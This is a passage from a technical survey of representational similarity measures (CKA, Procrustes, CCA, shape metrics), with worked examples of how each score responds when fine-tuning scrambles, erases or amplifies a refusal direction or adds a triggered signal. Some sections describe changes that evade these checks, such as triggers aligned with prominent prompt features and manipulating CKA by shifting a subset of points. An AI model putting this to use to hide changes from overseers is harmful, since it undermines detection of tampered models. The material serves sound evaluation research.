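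The estimator matters most when prompts are few. Every prompt is similar to itself in both models, so the diagonals of the two tables push HSIC up regardless of how the models compare. This is the source of the upward bias that Murphy and colleagues described. The unbiased estimator removes the diagonal's contribution. For centred data and a linear kernel, *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026), which compares models that turn scientific articles into vectors, uses a compact form of it:

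$$h_{XY}=\|X^\top Y\|_F^2-\frac{n}{n-2}\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\|y_i\|^2+\frac{\|X\|_F^2\,\|Y\|_F^2}{(n-1)(n-2)},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{debiased}}=\frac{h_{XY}}{\sqrt{h_{XX}\,h_{YY}}}.$$

The ratio can be biased even though each of its parts is unbiased, and it can be negative. In the example, h_XY is 400 − 520 + 173.3 = 53.3, and the score falls from 0.62 to 0.18. *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) describes a third estimator, which centres the tables first and then drops the diagonal. It gives 0.36. The scores differ this much because there are only four prompts.

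According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), some researchers also turn CKA into a distance, either by taking its arccosine or by subtracting it from 1. Another variant uses only each input's nearest neighbours. A reported CKA score is therefore reproducible only if the paper states the kernel (with σ, if there is one), the estimator and any such transformation.

### Procrustes distance

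Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations as close as possible to the other and measures what is left:

$$\mathcal{P}(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F.$$

The minimum has a closed form. Expanding the square gives

$$\|XQ-Y\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top X^\top Y),$$

and only the last term depends on Q. The remaining steps maximise it.

1. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ.
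2. Substitute it. The trace becomes Σᵢ sᵢzᵢᵢ, where the sᵢ are the singular values and the zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀQᵀU.
3. Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity, which means Q = UVᵀ.
4. The trace then equals the sum of the singular values, so

$$\mathcal{P}^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*.$$

Rotating Y onto X instead gives the same distance, with the transposed rotation VUᵀ. (The lemma in the supplement of Williams and colleagues prints UVᵀ for this case, but their proof arrives at VUᵀ.)

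For the four prompts, the squared distance is 20 + 52 − 2·28 = 16. Subtracting the matrices directly also gives 16, because unit 2 moved by 2 on each prompt. Rotating one matrix therefore can't reduce the distance here.

The number 16 means little without knowing how large the activations are. One remedy is to divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm first. Ding and colleagues use the squared distance, which then lies between 0 and 2, and in the example it is 0.26. Another is to report the angle between the matrices after the best rotation,

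$$\theta(X,Y)=\arccos\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F},$$

which is 29.7 degrees here.

### The same distance without a rotation

Procrustes distance and CKA seem to belong to different families, since one aligns the units of two models and the other compares tables of prompts. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, show that Procrustes distance belongs to both. It equals the Bures distance between the centred tables K_X and K_Y. This distance is familiar in quantum information theory, where physicists use it to measure how distinguishable two quantum states are:

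$$\mathcal{B}^2(K_X,K_Y)=\mathrm{tr}K_X+\mathrm{tr}K_Y-2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(K_X^{1/2}K_YK_X^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

The first two terms match those of the Procrustes formula, because the trace of K_X is the sum of all squared activations. The last term also matches. The matrix inside the outer square root is MMᵀ, with M = K_X^{1/2}Y, so the trace of its root is the sum of M's singular values. X differs from K_X^{1/2} only by an orthogonal factor (after adding columns of zeros where the shapes differ), which does not change the non-zero singular values of the product with Y, so the sum equals ‖XᵀY‖_*. In the example, one table has non-zero eigenvalues 16 and 4, and the other has 16 and 36 along the same two directions. The last trace is √(16·16) + √(4·36) = 28, as before.

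A researcher can choose the form that uses smaller matrices. With 500 prompts and 4,096 units, the tables are 500 by 500, while XᵀY is 4,096 by 4,096. The alignment form also yields the rotation, which the researcher can inspect.

Dividing the last trace by the sizes of the two tables gives the normalised Bures similarity, or NBS:

$$\mathrm{NBS}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}K_X\,\mathrm{tr}K_Y}}=\cos\theta(X,Y).$$

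It is 28/√1040, or about 0.87, for the four prompts. CKA was 0.62 on the same data. Part of the gap arises because CKA is on a squared scale, and squaring NBS brings it down to 0.75. Harvey and colleagues write the two measures in parallel to isolate the rest:

$$\mathrm{NBS}^2=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*^2}{\|K_X\|_*\,\|K_Y\|_*},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|K_X\|_F\,\|K_Y\|_F}.$$

CKA and Procrustes differ only in the matrix norm they use. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), CKA weights what two models share by the sum of the squared singular values (the squared Frobenius norm), and Procrustes by their plain sum (the nuclear norm). Squaring gives more weight to large singular values, so language contributes 57 per cent of the nuclear norm (16 of 28) but 64 per cent of the squared Frobenius norm (256 of 400).

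CKA and NBS can differ much more when there are many components. On randomly generated matrices, Harvey and colleagues found scores that differed by a factor of two or three. They also derived limits on the difference, but these loosen as the rank of the tables grows and allow very large gaps for hundreds of prompts. *Contravariance Theory* proves that a high CKA implies a low error after the best rotation and rescaling, but how high it has to be depends on the number of components. Suppose both models share one component with a sum of squares of 1,000, and each model also has a thousand components that are unrelated to the other model's, each with a sum of squares of 1. CKA is then 0.999, and NBS is 0.5.

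### Shape metrics and partial whitening

The shape metrics of Williams and colleagues apply a preparatory step φ to each matrix and then minimise over the chosen set of transformations G:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{T\in G}\|X^\phi-Y^\phi T\|_F,\qquad \theta(X,Y)=\min_{T\in G}\arccos\frac{\langle X^\phi,Y^\phi T\rangle}{\|X^\phi\|_F\,\|Y^\phi\|_F}.$$

If G contains all rotations and reflections and φ only centres the data, these are the two forms of Procrustes distance above. If G contains only permutations, computing the distance means finding the best pairing of units, which standard algorithms for the assignment problem do efficiently. In the example, matching each unit with itself gives the smallest distance, 4, while swapping the units gives √72, or about 8.5.

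G must be a group of transformations that preserve distances. This rules out minimising over all invertible matrices directly, because fitting Y to X would then generally leave a different error from fitting X to Y, and the distance would depend on the order of the models. Linear invariance has to come from φ instead. The main text of the paper uses the whitening step

$$X^{\phi}=HX\big(\alpha I+(1-\alpha)(X^\top HX)^{-1/2}\big),$$

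with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the result is Procrustes distance. At α = 0 it corresponds to CCA, which turns out to be Procrustes alignment of fully whitened data, so the cosine of the resulting angle is the mean canonical correlation.

For α between 0 and 1, each singular value *s* of X becomes αs + (1 − α). At α = 0.5, the base model's singular values change from 4 and 2 to 2.5 and 1.5, and the fine-tuned model's change from 4 and 6 to 2.5 and 3.5. The angle between the models is 0 degrees at α = 0, 23.5 degrees at α = 0.5 and 29.7 degrees at α = 1.

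The supplement to the same paper defines partial whitening differently, as

$$X^{\phi}=X\big((1-\alpha)X^\top X+\alpha I\big)^{-1/2}$$

for centred X. The two definitions agree on the angle at both ends but not between them, and at α = 0.5 the second gives 2.8 degrees instead of 23.5. The discrepancy widens with the size of the activations. When the singular values are far above 1, the first formula at α = 0.5 behaves almost like Procrustes distance and the second almost like CCA. The second has a practical advantage when there are more units than prompts. XᵀX then has no inverse, so the first formula fails as written for any α below 1, whereas the second works for any α above 0. A paper that reports an intermediate α needs to say which formula it used and how it scaled the data.

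### What a true metric adds

A distance counts as a metric if it meets three conditions. It is zero only for representations that the researcher has chosen to treat as equivalent, it is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality:

$$d(X,Y)\le d(X,Z)+d(Z,Y).$$

The requirements on G ensure that the shape distance between two models is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Suppose one transformation best aligns Y with Z, and another best aligns Z with X. Because G is a group, applying the first and then the second is also an allowed way to align Y with X. The second transformation preserves distances, so applying it to both Z and the aligned Y leaves the mismatch between them unchanged. The mismatch between X and Y under the combined alignment is therefore at most the sum of the X-to-Z and Z-to-Y distances, and the best alignment of Y with X can't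 have a larger mismatch than the combined one.

Subtracting a similarity from 1 does not generally give a metric. Suppose that halfway through fine-tuning, a checkpoint Z had only doubled unit 2. The table compares the two steps with the direct distance.

| Distance | X to Z | Z to Y | Sum of the steps | X to Y directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular Procrustes | 18.4° | 11.3° | 29.7° | 29.7° |
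| 1 − NBS | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1 − CKA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Angles add up over successive steps in the same direction, but 1 minus the cosine grows roughly with the square of the angle when the angle is small. Two equal small steps therefore give about four times the value of one. Taking the arccosine of the similarity recovers the angle for both CKA and NBS.

Williams and colleagues looked for violations of the triangle inequality in real data. They tested a heuristic from earlier work, 1 minus the mean canonical correlation, but applied it at α = 1, where it equals 1 − NBS, so the results do not describe plain CCA. They counted the pairs of networks for which the path through at least one third network was shorter than the direct distance. They found 17 such pairs out of 1,128 among recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, and 10,128 out of 100,000 randomly sampled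 pairs in the first layer of image classifiers from the NAS-Bench-101 collection. A common form of representational similarity analysis, which compares tables of distances by rank correlation, had violations in 14 of the 1,128 brain pairs. Although violations were rare among the brain regions, grouping the regions into a tree with the heuristic and with the true metric gave trees that were only about 85 per cent similar.

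They expected violations to be more common when many networks lie close together, as the checkpoints of a single fine-tuning run do, because the arccosine is most strongly curved near a similarity of 1. If each of ten stages moves the model by at most 2 degrees under a metric, the total change is at most 20 degrees, but adding up 1 − CKA values is not guaranteed to give an upper bound on the total.

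Lange and colleagues point out that even a trivial rule, which assigns 0 to equivalent representations and 1 to all others, meets the three conditions for a metric. They therefore also require that a distance correspond to the length of some path, or to the limit of such lengths. Angular CKA meets this requirement because it measures arcs on a sphere of normalised tables. They used it to calculate the shortest path from an image classifier's input to its target labels, and how far along that path each layer was. The same calculation could show whether successive checkpoints keep moving in one direction or double back.

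However, the triangle inequality does not matter when comparing only two models. Taking the arccosine also never changes which of two pairs is more similar, and it cannot reveal a change that the underlying score ignores.

### Two changes, two orderings

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. A second fine-tuned version of the four-prompt model leaves unit 2 at its original size but swaps its values on the two German prompts, so the unit's column becomes (1, −1, −1, 1), the scrambled direction from the first section. The tripled version makes the same four decisions as the original model, while the scrambled version refuses the harmless German request and answers the harmful one.

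| Measure | Unit 2 tripled | Unit 2 scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, 99 per cent of variance | 1 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, one component per model | 0 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0.67 |
| CKA, linear | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| CKA, linear, debiased | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| CKA, RBF, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Normalised Bures similarity | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Procrustes distance, squared | 16 | 8 |
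| Procrustes distance, angular | 29.7° | 36.9° |
| Shape metric, α = 0.5 (first formula) | 23.5° | 42.7° |
| Shape metric, α = 0 | 0° | 60° |

All three versions of CKA place the harmless change, tripling, farther from the base model than the damaging one, scrambling. Tripling raises refusal from 20 to 69 per cent of the variance, which has a large effect on CKA. Scrambling affects only a component with 20 per cent of the variance, and CKA's squared weights reduce that component's influence further. CCA gives the opposite order because it weights both components equally. SVCCA can give either order, depending on the threshold. The order under Procrustes distance depends on normalisation. The raw distance is larger for the tripled version, whose activations have grown, and the angular distance is larger for the scrambled one.

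## How far a small change moves each score

In the four-prompt model, refusal accounted for 20 per cent of the variance, and scrambling it lowered CKA only to 0.94. One direction among thousands will usually account for much less. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives how far CKA and normalised Bures similarity (NBS, the cosine of the Procrustes angle) fall when a component of a given size stops matching.

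### One component replaced by noise

The derivation compares a matrix X with a copy Y in which noise has replaced one principal component.

1. Describe each component of X by its pattern over the prompts (a unit vector u_i), its variance λ_i and its axis in activation space.
2. For component *k*, swap u_k for a random pattern with the same variance. Keep its axis and all the other components.
3. The other patterns still match perfectly, and patterns of different components do not overlap. With many prompts, a random pattern hardly overlaps with any fixed one either, so set every overlap that involves the noise to zero.
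4. Put these overlaps into the component formula for CKA. The numerator was the sum of the squared variances, and it loses the term λ_k². The denominator stays the same because no variance has changed.
5. For NBS, write XᵀY in the principal axes. Up to a common factor, it is a diagonal matrix of the λ_i with a zero in position *k*. Its nuclear norm is the sum of these entries, so it loses λ_k.

The results are

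$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

CKA falls in proportion to the square of the component's variance, and NBS falls in proportion to the variance itself. The mean canonical correlation falls by 1/*p* regardless of the variance, where *p* is the number of components.

A hypothetical layer has 21 components: one with variance 50, ten with variance 4 each and ten with variance 1 each. The variances sum to 100 and their squares sum to 2,670.

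| Components scrambled | Share of variance | CKA | NBS | Procrustes angle | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of variance 1 | 1% | 0.9996 | 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.952 |
| One of variance 4 | 4% | 0.994 | 0.96 | 16.3° | 0.952 |
| All ten of variance 1 | 10% | 0.996 | 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.524 |
| All except the largest | 50% | 0.936 | 0.50 | 60° | 0.048 |
| Only the largest | 50% | 0.064 | 0.50 | 60° | 0.952 |

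CKA is still 0.936 when 20 of the 21 components are replaced with noise, but it drops to 0.064 when only the largest component is replaced. Both changes remove the same amount of variance, and NBS is 0.50 in both cases. CKA also falls further when a single variance-4 component is lost than when all ten variance-1 components are lost.

Under these formulas, scrambling a component lowers CKA more than NBS if the component's variance exceeds Σλ²/Σλ, which is 26.7 here, and less if its variance is smaller. Only the largest component exceeds this threshold. Real layers seem to behave similarly. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neighbouring layers within a model and found that the top three components largely determined how CKA varied with depth. When the comparison included the top ten, it no longer matched CKA.

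#### What the arccosine adds

The arccosine that turns NBS into the Procrustes angle is infinitely steep at 1. If a scrambled component holds a small share *s* of the variance, the angle is roughly

$$\theta=\arccos(1-s)\approx\sqrt{2s}\ \text{radians}.$$

A share of 1 per cent gives an angle of 8.1 degrees, and a share of 0.01 per cent still gives 0.8 degrees. Cloos and colleagues rescale the angle so that 0 degrees scores 1 and 90 degrees scores 0. The variance-1 component lowers this angular Procrustes score to 0.91, but lowers NBS only to 0.99. Taking the arccosine of CKA also magnifies the change, but CKA drops less to begin with, so the angle is only 1.6 degrees.

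The magnification applies equally to sampling error, so small differences become easier to see but no more reliable. Readers also have to check whether a paper applied it. *Geometric Stability* (2026) defines "Procrustes similarity" as 1 minus a scaled squared distance, which for matrices of unit size equals NBS, with no magnification.

### Tests on brain recordings

Cloos and colleagues checked the formulas on five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys that were judging moving dots, reaching for targets, or looking at objects and textures. Each set had 141 to 1,220 neurons. They replaced one component at a time with Gaussian noise of equal variance and compared the result with the original recording. CKA followed the predicted quadratic curve, and NBS followed the predicted straight line. Since the formulas are algebra apart from step 3, this mainly confirms that chance overlaps were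 small enough to ignore in data of that size.

Their other experiments ran in the opposite direction, starting with a table of random numbers the same shape as a recording and adjusting it by gradient ascent until its similarity to the recording was close to 1. As the similarity rose, they measured how well the synthetic table predicted each principal component of the recording.

Optimisation always captured the largest component first. In a simple two-component case, maximising angular Procrustes similarity captured the second component fairly early, whereas maximising CKA did so only when the score was very high. This gap vanished when the two components had equal variance and widened as the second one shrank. The monkey recordings showed the same pattern. When the researchers replaced a recording with random Gaussian data that had the same component variances, the curves hardly changed,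 which suggests that the score at which a component is captured depends largely on the spectrum. This partly justifies using an invented spectrum here.

They also trained classifiers to read task information from the synthetic tables, such as whether the animal was attending to colour or motion. In recordings from the frontal eye field, which helps control gaze, synthetic data with a CKA close to 1 still carried less of this information than the real recording. No single threshold separated good scores from bad ones. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough for one dataset, but another needed more than 0.8.

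This is good evidence that CKA can be high even when task information is missing. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the synthetic tables started as pure noise and were optimised towards the target, whereas a fine-tuned model starts at a perfect match and moves away. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that their curves reflect the optimiser as well as the measure. Recordings also capture only some of a brain region's neurons, which *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* showed lowers both CKA and CCA, whereas a researcher comparing language models can read every unit.

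#### High Procrustes, high CKA

Cloos and colleagues tested how tightly two measures constrain each other. They chose a grid of target pairs, such as a CKA of 0.9 with an angular Procrustes score of 0.3, adjusted a synthetic table to come as close as possible to each pair, and mapped which combinations were reachable. On the frontal eye field recordings, a high angular Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but tables with a high CKA could have a much lower angular Procrustes score.

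The table above shows why. Noise in many small components changes the Procrustes score a lot and the CKA score very little. Changes that move the CKA score a lot usually involve a large component, and they also move the Procrustes score.

But this finding comes from one dataset and does not hold in general. Suppose the scrambled component holds 1 per cent of the variance and 10,000 equal components share the rest. NBS is still 0.99, as before, but CKA is just under 0.5, because the scrambled component is by far the largest in that layer. Variance is much less evenly spread in activations with one or a few dominant components, so the asymmetry probably holds for language models.

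### The five small changes on one spectrum

Scrambling is one of five ways a direction can change, and the other four can be worked out on the same 21-component layer. Let the refusal signal be one of the variance-1 components, equal to +1 on the half of the prompts that the model refuses and −1 on the rest. The table also includes complete erasure, the limiting case of shrinking a direction. SVCCA here keeps 90 per cent of the variance, which in the base model means exactly the 11 largest components.

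| Change | CKA | NBS | Procrustes angle | Mean CCA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 0.9996 | 0.990 | 8.1° | 0.952 | 1 |
| Amplified, here doubled | 0.998 | 0.995 | 5.6° | 1 | 1 |
| Erased | 0.9998 | 0.995 | 5.7° | 1 | 1 |
| Moved to an unused axis | 1 | 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| New direction on 1% of prompts | 0.9998 | 0.995 | 5.7° | 1 | 1 |
| New direction on 50% of prompts | 0.900 | 0.894 | 26.6° | 1 | 1 |
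| Constant shift | 1 | 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |

Scrambling leaves the model's refusals at chance, so half of its decisions are wrong, yet CKA still rounds to 1.00. A milder, more realistic change is harder to detect. If the signal has the wrong sign on one prompt in ten, chosen at random, the old and new patterns correlate at 0.8, which gives a CKA of 0.9999, an NBS of 0.998 and an angle of 3.6 degrees. Flipping the sign on every prompt would be the worst change, since the model would refuse exactly the requests it used to answer, but all the measures in the table would give it a perfect score because it is a reflection.

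Mean CCA, which weights all components equally, changes most when a component is scrambled. A partially whitened shape metric falls in between, with an angle that grows from 8.1 to 17.8 degrees as whitening becomes complete. Mean CCA's advantage depends on having few components. With 500 components and enough prompts to tell them apart, scrambling one would lower mean CCA by only 0.002. SVCCA does not detect the change because it has already discarded the component.

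#### Amplified and erased directions

Doubling the coordinate raises its variance from 1 to 4, which CCA ignores. CKA falls by 0.0017, over four times as much as it falls when the coordinate is scrambled, even though doubling the signal leaves the decision unchanged on all these prompts. NBS ranks the two changes in the opposite order. CKA and NBS disagreed in the same way in the four-prompt model, and they still do here, with the coordinate at 1 per cent of the variance.

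Enough amplification brings CKA close to zero. Multiplying the refusal coordinate by 100 makes it the dominant component and lowers CKA to 0.02, even though a linear map still predicts either model's activations perfectly from the other's. *Contravariance Theory* proves in general that CKA can be arbitrarily close to zero when linear prediction is perfect.

Erasing the direction changes the scores little, although the same intervention stopped chat models refusing in experiments by Arditi and colleagues. CKA falls by 0.0002. The erased model's 20 remaining components are all in the base model too, so CCA is 1 when averaged over the smaller dimension and 0.952 when the total is divided by the original 21.

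#### New directions

A new direction that adds an offset *c* to a fraction *p* of the prompts, and nothing to the others, has variance

$$\nu=c^2\,p(1-p).$$

If the new pattern is unrelated to the existing ones, the numerators of both measures stay the same and only the fine-tuned model's size grows:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum\lambda_i^2}{\sum\lambda_i^2+\nu^2}},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum\lambda_i}{\sum\lambda_i+\nu}}.$$

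The table uses an offset of 10, which is as large as the typical distance of a prompt from the average in this layer. When the offset occurs on 1 per cent of prompts, its variance is 0.99, and neither CKA nor NBS moves much. At 10 per cent the variance is 9, with a CKA of 0.985 and an NBS of 0.958. At 50 per cent the variance is 25, just below the break-even value of 26.7, and the two scores are nearly equal. The same internal change can therefore give a CKA of 0.9998 or 0.900, depending on how many of the test prompts trigger it. CCA misses the change at any frequency if it averages over the smaller dimension, because everything in the base model is still present in the fine-tuned one.

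A large enough offset makes CKA more sensitive than NBS. If one prompt in a hundred moves by 100 instead of 10, CKA drops to 0.46 and NBS to 0.71. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, exploited this weakness to change CKA values without substantially changing what the networks did. Murphy and colleagues summarise their result as a sensitivity to translating a subset of the points. Enough noise also lowers CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except that one also contains strong irrelevant noise across many units. As the noise grows, CKA falls to at most about √(*k*/*P*), where *k* is the number of dimensions in the clean representation and *P* the number of inputs. For the invented layer and 500 prompts, that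 is 0.2. A low CKA therefore does not prove that behaviour has changed.

#### The axis a new signal uses

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, give a more general bound. If E is the change in the centred activations, then for small changes

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\lesssim\frac{2\,\|E\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F}.$$

The terms proportional to E cancel between numerator and denominator, so halving a change cuts the loss in CKA to about a quarter.

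The bound depends only on the size of the change, but CKA also depends on where the change occurs. Suppose fine-tuning adds a new signal of variance 1, unrelated to anything the layer already represents. If the signal has its own axis, CKA is 0.9998. If it lies along the axis of the largest component, CKA is 0.982, so the drop from 1 is almost a hundred times larger. NBS is 0.995 in both cases. CKA is therefore poor at detecting signals on low-variance axes but can detect a small signal on a high-variance axis.

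### What the figures assume

These scores rest on some idealisations, the most important being that noise and new signals are unrelated to the existing components. If the new direction with offset 10 is active on every German prompt and no others, and prompt language is the layer's largest component, CKA is 0.997 instead of 0.900, and NBS is 0.995 instead of 0.894. The new signal mostly repeats a distinction that the layer already made, so it affects both scores only as much as a slight stretch of the existing component would. A trigger that coincides with a prominent feature of the prompts is therefore much harder to detect than the table suggests.

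The figures also assume many prompts. The squared overlap between two random patterns over *n* prompts averages about 1/(*n* − 1), or 0.002 for 500 prompts, which is negligible with 21 components. But a real layer can have as many components as there are prompts, and then the chance overlaps add up. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so debiasing only partly helps.

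Finally, the layer has far fewer components than either units or prompts. An unused axis exists only if the activations don't fill every dimension, and they never do when there are fewer prompts than units. But the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues implies that with so few prompts, CCA's score of 0.952 for the scrambled direction would almost certainly become 1.

### Agreement averaged over many readouts

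Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, offer another way to understand these numbers, based on what a linear readout could extract from each model. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's units, which is also the first thing the next layer computes.

Let the target *z* be a list with one number per prompt, such as +1 for "refuse" and −1 for "answer". For each model, find the weights whose output best matches *z*, with a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is on the squared weights, the best output is proportional to K_X*z* for the base model and K_Y*z* for the fine-tuned one, where K_X and K_Y are the two tables of similarities between prompts. The agreement between the outputs is their dot product,

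$$z^\top K_X K_Y\,z.$$

Averaging over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance gives tr(K_XK_Y), the numerator of CKA. Dividing by each model's agreement with itself then gives CKA exactly. Penalising the size of the output instead of the weights gives the mean squared canonical correlation. Both scores therefore measure how well two models agree on average across every possible labelling of the prompts, including many arbitrary ones that no later layer uses.

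In the invented layer, one readout contributes little to the total. If the target is the refusal pattern itself, scrambling reduces the agreement from 1 to 0, so a readout trained for refusal can no longer recover it. The total over all 21 patterns falls only from 2,670 to 2,669, with the largest component supplying 2,500. Under CCA's penalty, each pattern counts equally, and the total falls from 21 to 20.

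Harvey and colleagues prove inequalities that connect Procrustes distance to the average difference between readouts, though the distance is not itself such an average. When the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised activations is small, the average difference must be small too. A small average difference guarantees a small Procrustes distance only if the two similarity tables differ along few patterns, and even then the guarantee is loose. With both tables scaled to a trace of 1, scrambling the refusal component produces an average squared readout difference of 0.0002 and a squared Procrustes distance of 0.02, the largest the inequality allows for that average difference.

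Harvey and colleagues also consider the best and worst cases over all targets, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_XK_Y + K_YK_X). The worst case is poorly suited to finding one broken readout, because even two identical models have a worst case of 0. This happens because, after centring, a target with the same value on every prompt always has an agreement of 0. The same paper makes a more promising suggestion, which is to fix the target *z* in advance when there is a hypothesis to test. With refusal as the target, the scrambled model's loss is complete and obvious.

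Usama and Chang's experiments on real language models show that a targeted readout can detect a change that an averaged score misses. They ran each model with and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) and computed CKA between the two sets of activations over the tokens of each query. They also trained a classifier to identify the type of system prompt from the difference in activations. Across 14 models, its accuracy averaged 97.8 per cent, against 21 per cent by chance, and never fell below 85 per cent at any layer. CKA ranged from 0.88 to 1 and stayed close to 1 for safety instructions. Procrustes scores were very strongly correlated with CKA, at 0.99.

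Usama and Chang conclude that the models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, but the CKA scores do not establish this. The classifier received the differences before centring, so it could easily recognise an instruction that added nearly the same vector to every token. CKA would miss that change because centring removes almost all of it, yet such a vector can be enough to make a model refuse. The 100 queries were also ordinary questions and writing tasks, so the models had little to refuse even with a safety instruction.

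## How the measures fared in controlled tests

Several research groups have altered real networks in known ways and checked which scores changed. Most of the networks were BERT, a text encoder from 2018, or small image classifiers, and are now outdated. The largest language model tested has 1.7 billion parameters. The measures have not changed since, so the older results still show how each one behaves on real activations.

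### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues borrowed two terms from statistical testing. A measure is sensitive if its score changes when a network's function changes, and specific if its score stays the same when the function does not change. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a measure that always gives a large difference is perfectly sensitive and one that always gives zero is perfectly specific.

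Both terms need a ground truth, which initially came from two intuitions. The first is that networks should have similar representations if they differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The second is that removing important components from a representation should make it different from the original.

The first test used five pairs of BERT models with different pretraining seeds, each with 12 layers of 768 units, and compared every layer of one model with every layer of both. PWCCA failed because it rated layer 7 of the first model as closer to every other layer of that model than to layer 7 of the second. CKA did best, rating the second model's layer 7 as closer than layers only three steps away in the first model. Procrustes distance needed a gap of four or five layers. PWCCA probably gave false alarms because random initialisation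 adds noise mainly to unimportant components, which measures based on CCA may weight too heavily. These components are preserved across the layers of one network but differ between separately trained networks.

For the second test, the researchers deleted a layer's principal components, smallest first, and measured the distance between the original and what was left. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations to tell positive from negative film reviews. A distance counted as detectable once it exceeded the noise floor, the average distance between two seeds. In BERT's last layer, the measures differed widely in how much had to be deleted before the distance exceeded this floor.

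| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Components left, of 768 | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By the time CKA rose above the noise floor, the probe had lost more than half of that advantage, as expected from the squared weighting of variances.

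PWCCA's good result depends on how it averages correlations. The remaining components still correlate perfectly with the originals, so the distance grows only because the average counts each deleted component as a correlation of 0.

These percentages do not apply to comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The noise floor here is high because models from two pretraining seeds have unrelated starting weights. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so the floor for that comparison would be much lower. All three measures would then cross their floors after fewer deletions, and possibly in a different order, because each has its own floor.

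### Ranking models by what they do

Ding and colleagues then replaced intuition with measured behaviour. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a set of representations that vary in a known respect, such as seed or layer.
2. Measure some function *f* for each one, for example a probe's accuracy or the whole model's accuracy on a test.
3. Take the most accurate as the reference, A.
4. For every representation B, compute the distance d(A, B) and the difference in function |f(A) − f(B)|.
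5. Correlate the rank order of the distances with the rank order of the differences.

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. A measure has to be both sensitive and specific to score well. Where the researchers examined several layers, the figures are averages across those layers.

| What varied | Function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
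|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed, layer | Probe on question answering (QNLI) | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed, layer | Probe on film reviews (SST-2) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed, deleted components | Probe on film reviews (SST-2) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
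| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on the Numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Training seed (image classifiers) | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | not computed |

CKA scores best when the layer varies and worst when low-variance components are removed, while PWCCA does the reverse. Across the six language tests, Procrustes distance ranks first only on the antonym test, but it comes close to the best score on most of the others. It also has the highest average over all six, though by small margins (0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA).

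The HANS test is the most relevant to fine-tuning. It uses 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on the part of HANS used here. In that part, the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it, as in "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

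The researchers computed all the distances on ordinary sentences, not on HANS. The distances still correlated with accuracy on HANS, so a difference in behaviour can be detectable in representations of inputs that do not elicit it. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to random seeds, which had counted against it in the first test, therefore reflected real differences between models.

The relationship is weak, however. A rank correlation of 0.568 accounts for about a third of the variation in rank across 100 models that differed enormously in accuracy. It describes a trend across the whole set and cannot show whether one particular pair behaves differently.

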